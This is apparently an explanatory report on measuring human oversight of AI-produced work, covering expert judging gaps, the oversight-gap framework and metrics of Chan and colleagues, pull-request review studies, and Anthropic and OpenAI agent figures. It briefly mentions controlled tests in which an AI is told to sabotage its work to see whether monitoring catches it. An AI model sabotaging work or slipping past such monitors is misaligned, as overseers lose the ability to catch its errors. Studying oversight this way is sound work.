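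The gap between humans and AI in producing work can also differ from the gap in judging it. For 33 of the EuroExec questions, the experts who wrote the questions also wrote answers. Other experts, who didn't know which answers came from people, judged that 92.4% of the human answers solved the question and preferred them to every model's answer in 74% of rankings. These results probably overstate the human lead, because the question writers had also written the grading checklists and had rewritten their questions, about 30 times on average, until an AI model failed to meet enough of the criteria.

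Even if the experts are much better at writing answers, they may not be reliable judges of other people's. When two experts ranked the same set of answers, their rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.34, which means they put about two-thirds of pairs in the same order. Random rankings would agree on about half. Some of the disagreement may reflect reasonable differences in taste, but a company couldn't conclude from the 92.4% that one expert's approval is enough.

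Each extra division makes the estimates less certain. Three domains, two levels of difficulty and a split between producing and judging make 12 groups. With 600 judgments for people and 600 for the model, each group has 50 of each, and its gap has a margin of error of about 17 points. Arnal and colleagues calculate that it takes about 100 questions to reliably rank models that are next to each other in their results, but their finance section has only 74. It therefore makes sense to divide the results only where a difference is expected, and to choose the divisions before seeing the data, because someone who tries enough divisions will eventually find a group where people seem to be falling behind.

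### Ways of reporting the gap

The company could report the invented results for emails, spreadsheets and security code in several ways.

| Report | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Table by domain | Narrower in two domains, wider in one | Needs many items, and readers must weigh the domains themselves |
| Worst domain | 10 points in both generations | Sensitive to chance, and omits changes elsewhere |
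| Average weighted by stakes | Rises from 3 points to 6.4 | Someone has to estimate the stakes |
| Range over plausible weights | Change between −1.6 and +3.8 points | May not settle the direction |

A table by domain is the best starting point, because readers can calculate all the other figures from it with their own weights. But the choice of domains can hide a problem, as a single row for "consulting" would have done in the GPT-4 experiment. Estimates for small domains are also unreliable. Statisticians often move each domain's estimate part of the way towards the overall average, and further when the domain has few items. This reduces random error, but it can make a real problem in a small domain look less serious.

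Reporting the worst domain makes sense when one failure can cause a disaster and good results elsewhere can't compensate for it. In the example, the worst gap is 10 points both times, but it moved from spreadsheets to security code, so a report should name the domain as well as the gap. Chance also tends to exaggerate the worst result. Suppose the true gap is 5 points in each of ten domains, and people and the model each make 60 judgments per domain, with accuracy around 75%. The largest measured gap will then average about 17 points. Testing the worst domain again with new items would show how much of the gap was real.

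An average weighted by stakes comes closest to measuring what the company cares about, the harm that mistakes do. But anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can make the gap between human and AI judgment appear to narrow or widen. Publishing the weights in advance prevents that, although the estimates of harm may still be wrong. The same weights should apply on both dates being compared. If its work has changed a lot between them, the company can report the trend under both the old and the new weights.

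A range shows how much the uncertainty about weights matters. The one in the table is based on the assumption that a mistake in security code is between 5 and 20 times as harmful as one in an email. At 5 times, the average gap falls from 5.3 points in generation 1 to 3.6 in generation 2, and at 20 times it rises from 2.8 to 6.6. The company has to calculate the change separately for each set of weights. If it reported only the two ranges, 2.8 to 5.3 points and 3.6 to 6.6, readers might conclude that the gap had probably widened, even though it narrowed under some of the weights.

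One number is enough to describe the trend when every plausible set of weights gives the same direction. If the direction depends on the weights, as it does here, collecting more data of the same kind won't settle it. The company would have to find out how much harm a security mistake does, or decide separately for each kind of work. For example, it could adopt the new model for emails and spreadsheets and keep the old one for security code.

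## Oversight needed and oversight achieved in real work

In most experiments so far, someone judged every item. At work, people may approve an output without reading it, or nobody may look at it. A company's reviewers could score 90% on tests of every kind of work and still let most of the AI's output through unchecked. Whether checking keeps up with AI therefore also depends on how much checking the work needs and how much people do.

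### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, defines oversight of research and development at AI companies, where AI systems increasingly write the code, run experiments and analyse the results. People have oversight of this work to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing outputs for errors.

- Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs.
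- Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, people's time and monitoring tools.
- Oversight achieved is how much oversight actually happens.
- The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved.

Capacity doesn't appear in the last definition, but it helps explain where a gap comes from:

oversight gap = (demand − capacity) + (capacity − achieved).

The first bracket is oversight that nobody could provide. The second is oversight that people could have provided but didn't, perhaps because of cost or negligence.

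Here is an invented team that reviews AI-written changes to a company's software. Each change needs one review.

| Per month | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment gap on a fixed test | 10 points | 5 points |
| Changes that need review | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reviews the team could do | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Reviews the team does | 900 | 1,800 |
| Oversight gap, in reviews | 100 | 1,200 |
| Errors in all changes | 100 | 180 |
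| Errors that reviewers catch | 54 | 81 |
| Errors that escape | 46 | 99 |

With a better assistant, the reviewers have halved the model's lead over them. They now catch 75% of the errors in the changes they review, up from 60%, and the model makes errors in 6% of its changes, down from 10%. But the model now writes three times as many changes, so the oversight gap has grown twelvefold and more than twice as many errors escape. The escape rate, measured as a share of all changes, has still fallen from 4.6% to 3.3% because the number of changes has grown faster than the number of escaped errors.

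Of the 1,200 missing reviews in year 2, the team had no time for 600 and skipped the other 600. More staff or faster tools would help with the first 600 but not necessarily with the rest.

Higher stakes can widen the gap even if the volume of work stays the same. If mistakes in 1,000 of the 3,000 changes could do serious damage, the company might want two people to review each of those changes. It would then need 4,000 reviews, and the gap would grow to 2,200. Chan and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI research. If automation speeds up progress, a single decision to develop the next model could lead to a much larger jump in capability than it does today.

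The oversight gap can also narrow without any improvement in people's judgment. A more reliable model may need less checking, and AI agents leave detailed logs that can make their work easier to audit than a person's. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to review, although they may use it to make the models more capable.

Counting reviews is a simplification, because someone who clicks "approve" without understanding a change adds to the count but exercises little oversight. There is also no agreed level of demand for oversight, because people disagree about how much money and time safety is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on whether demand is rising or falling.

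### Metrics for companies

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, one of which traces defects back to the review that missed them. A company would take a random sample of AI outputs, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each output, it would record what kind of human review the output received, how much AI helped with that review, and what defects were found, when, and how serious they were.

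This metric includes only defects that somebody finds, and a company's tests may be better at finding people's mistakes than AI's. Comparing reviewed outputs with unreviewed ones can also mislead, because reviewers probably concentrate on the riskiest outputs, which would have had more defects anyway. Chan and colleagues consider this the oversight metric that takes a company the most work. The company has to decide what counts as a defect, which is hard for a scientific analysis, and keep track of which parts of each output AI wrote.

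Anthropic did something similar with bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai website, according to The Decoder's account of the company's *When AI builds itself*. Looking back at these bugs, the company concluded that automated review by Claude would have stopped roughly one in three from reaching users. Catching a third would be useful, since the company's checks at the time had missed them all. But the analysis covers only bugs that caused incidents, and the figure doesn't account for false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

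Time to discovery is how long a defect goes unnoticed. Measuring it takes little extra work once a company tracks defects and can tell which change introduced each one. The main distortion is that recent data leaves out slow discoveries. Nobody can yet count a defect in last month's code that will take a year to surface, so defects in new code always seem to be found quickly. To compare old and new code fairly, a company could count only the defects found within eight weeks of each change.

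To measure how much time researchers spend on oversight, Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts on-screen activity into categories such as writing code and reviewing AI outputs. It would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and it couldn't distinguish careful reading from scrolling. Managers also have to consider the volume of work, because if the same staff spend a steady 20% of their time on review while AI output triples, each output gets a third of the time it used to. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this measurement as moderate, since someone has to write the software and address employees' privacy concerns.

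One proposal is to survey the researchers involved in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or releasing a model. Respondents would report whether AI supplied the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and how people oversaw its work. They may understate AI's part to protect their reputations, and the survey doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. Asking the questions takes little work if the company adds them to its existing approval process. Agreeing on which decisions count as high-stakes takes more, and companies may not want to share the answers because they reveal strategy.

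Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together. If AI plays a growing part in major decisions while defects in its work become more common, that is more worrying than either trend alone. They also propose controlled tests in which researchers tell an AI system to sabotage its work and check whether the company's monitoring catches it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The unit of work was the pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews before someone merges it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year and encouraged developers to use AI to reach it.

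Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI and the rest to other changes at the company. More people were also submitting code, so the total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
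| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the later 310, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. If every change needs a human review, the oversight achieved more than doubled, but the gap between oversight needed and oversight achieved grew about ninefold.

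The company may not have thought that every change needed human review. Late in the period, it began to approve some changes automatically after AI review. This may be sensible for low-risk work, but that depends on how many errors the AI reviewers catch, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools. An approval without a comment is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

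The decline in review wasn't specific to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

### What a flat revert rate can mean

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. The missing reviews may still have been necessary, because developers revert a defective change only if somebody notices the defect. The same revert rate can result from few defects or from many that mostly go unnoticed.

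| Per 1,000 merged changes | Before | After, if review is still sound | After, if more defects go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a defect | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Defects that someone notices and reverts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Defects that stay in the code | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The last column is plausible because developers who have stopped reading most of the code are less likely to come across a defect in it later, and AI's mistakes may be harder to spot than the ones people used to make.

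Developers can also deal with a defect by writing a fix instead of reverting the change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository (code collection). This is only weak evidence against new defects, because someone else may have fixed the problem or it may have taken longer than two weeks to appear.

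Growth in pull requests causes a smaller distortion. Each month's reverts mostly undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer pull requests, so dividing by the current month's pull requests makes the revert rate too low. Pull requests at this company grew by about 9% a month, so a one-month delay between a change and its revert would lower the rate by about 8% (for example, from 2% to 1.84%).

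He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality. That seems right. The company could learn more by having independent experts inspect random samples of merged changes from before and after the shift to AI. If the share of changes with defects had doubled from 4% to 8%, inspecting about 550 changes from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase, assuming the experts found every defect.

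### Review comments in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues, who propose comprehension audits, also measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026, and counted only reviews and comments from the first eight weeks after someone submitted a change. They separately analysed accounts that merge hundreds of changes per quarter.

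For other accounts, the share of merged changes with a human review barely moved. It was about 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026 for changes with no detected AI use, and 71% for those with traces of AI. The difference between changes with and without traces of AI disappears when repositories are weighted by team size instead of number of changes, so a few busy repositories may account for it.

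Reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line. The first row below comes from Bodkin and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from the totals they report.

| Changes with a human review | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

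In changes with no trace of AI, comments per line fell by 54% but comments per change fell by only 24%, so most of the decline in comments per line came from changes getting larger. Changes with traces of AI were longer than those without, but received about the same number of comments each.

The number of comments per line is probably closer to what matters for oversight, since more code leaves more room for mistakes. However, the line counts include automatically generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers may reasonably skip. The study also counts only human comments, and reviewers might leave fewer of them because an AI reviewer has already pointed out the routine problems. Some comments may be questions or style suggestions rather than caught errors.

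Comparing AI-written code with the rest is difficult in this study because many AI tools leave no trace. The 17% of changes with detected AI use in spring 2026 is therefore a minimum, and the "no AI detected" group surely contains some AI-written code.

The high-volume accounts went from 5% of merged changes to 15%, while the share of their work that people reviewed fell from about 49% to 20%. In repositories that were active throughout, that share was still 44% in June 2026, though it varied widely from month to month. Much of the fall therefore came from these accounts contributing to different repositories.

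Other studies of pull requests differ on how much scrutiny AI-assisted work receives. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human changes did, although people merged the agents' work faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. Both results could be true, since some of the comments on an agent's work may be instructions to the agent, and a project can discuss a few changes at length while approving most of them with little scrutiny.

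### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Public repositories may be a poor guide to work inside the leading AI companies. Two of these companies published figures on their own work in September 2026. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

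OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use agents. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that by mid-August they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

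The two companies' figures aren't comparable because Anthropic classified work by who leads it, while OpenAI counted tasks in which a person stepped in. The same task could count towards both figures, since a person may correct Claude several times on a task that it leads.

The number of agent-workdays roughly indicates how little human attention each hour of agent work may get. If a researcher spent a fifth of the day checking agents' work, each hour of checking would have to cover more than 15 hours of agent work, assuming that human and agent workdays are equally long. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

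Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That slows the company down, but it also suggests that much of the code still waits for a reviewer. The company in He and colleagues' study kept up its pace by letting work bypass its reviewers.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said at what level its figures would lead it to limit automation. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors (Fortune, 2026). That makes it hard to say how much oversight would be enough.

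OpenAI's intervention rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch, because people also intervene to answer an agent's question, supply a missing file or change what they asked for. Suppose 20 of 100 successful tasks contain one error each, and people intervene in 55 of the 100. If 18 of those interventions correct an error, people have caught 90% of the errors, but if only five do, they have caught 25%.

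Restricting the figure to successful tasks adds another problem. A task that fails because people overlooked an error drops out of the figure, while a task with an error nobody ever notices may count as a success that needed no help.

A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If people intervened in 30% of tasks next year instead of 55%, the agents might have become more reliable, or people might have stopped looking closely. Bodkin and colleagues add that someone can intervene because a result has visibly failed, without understanding the code that produced it. To find out how many errors people miss, OpenAI would need experts to check a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened, along with some in which someone did.
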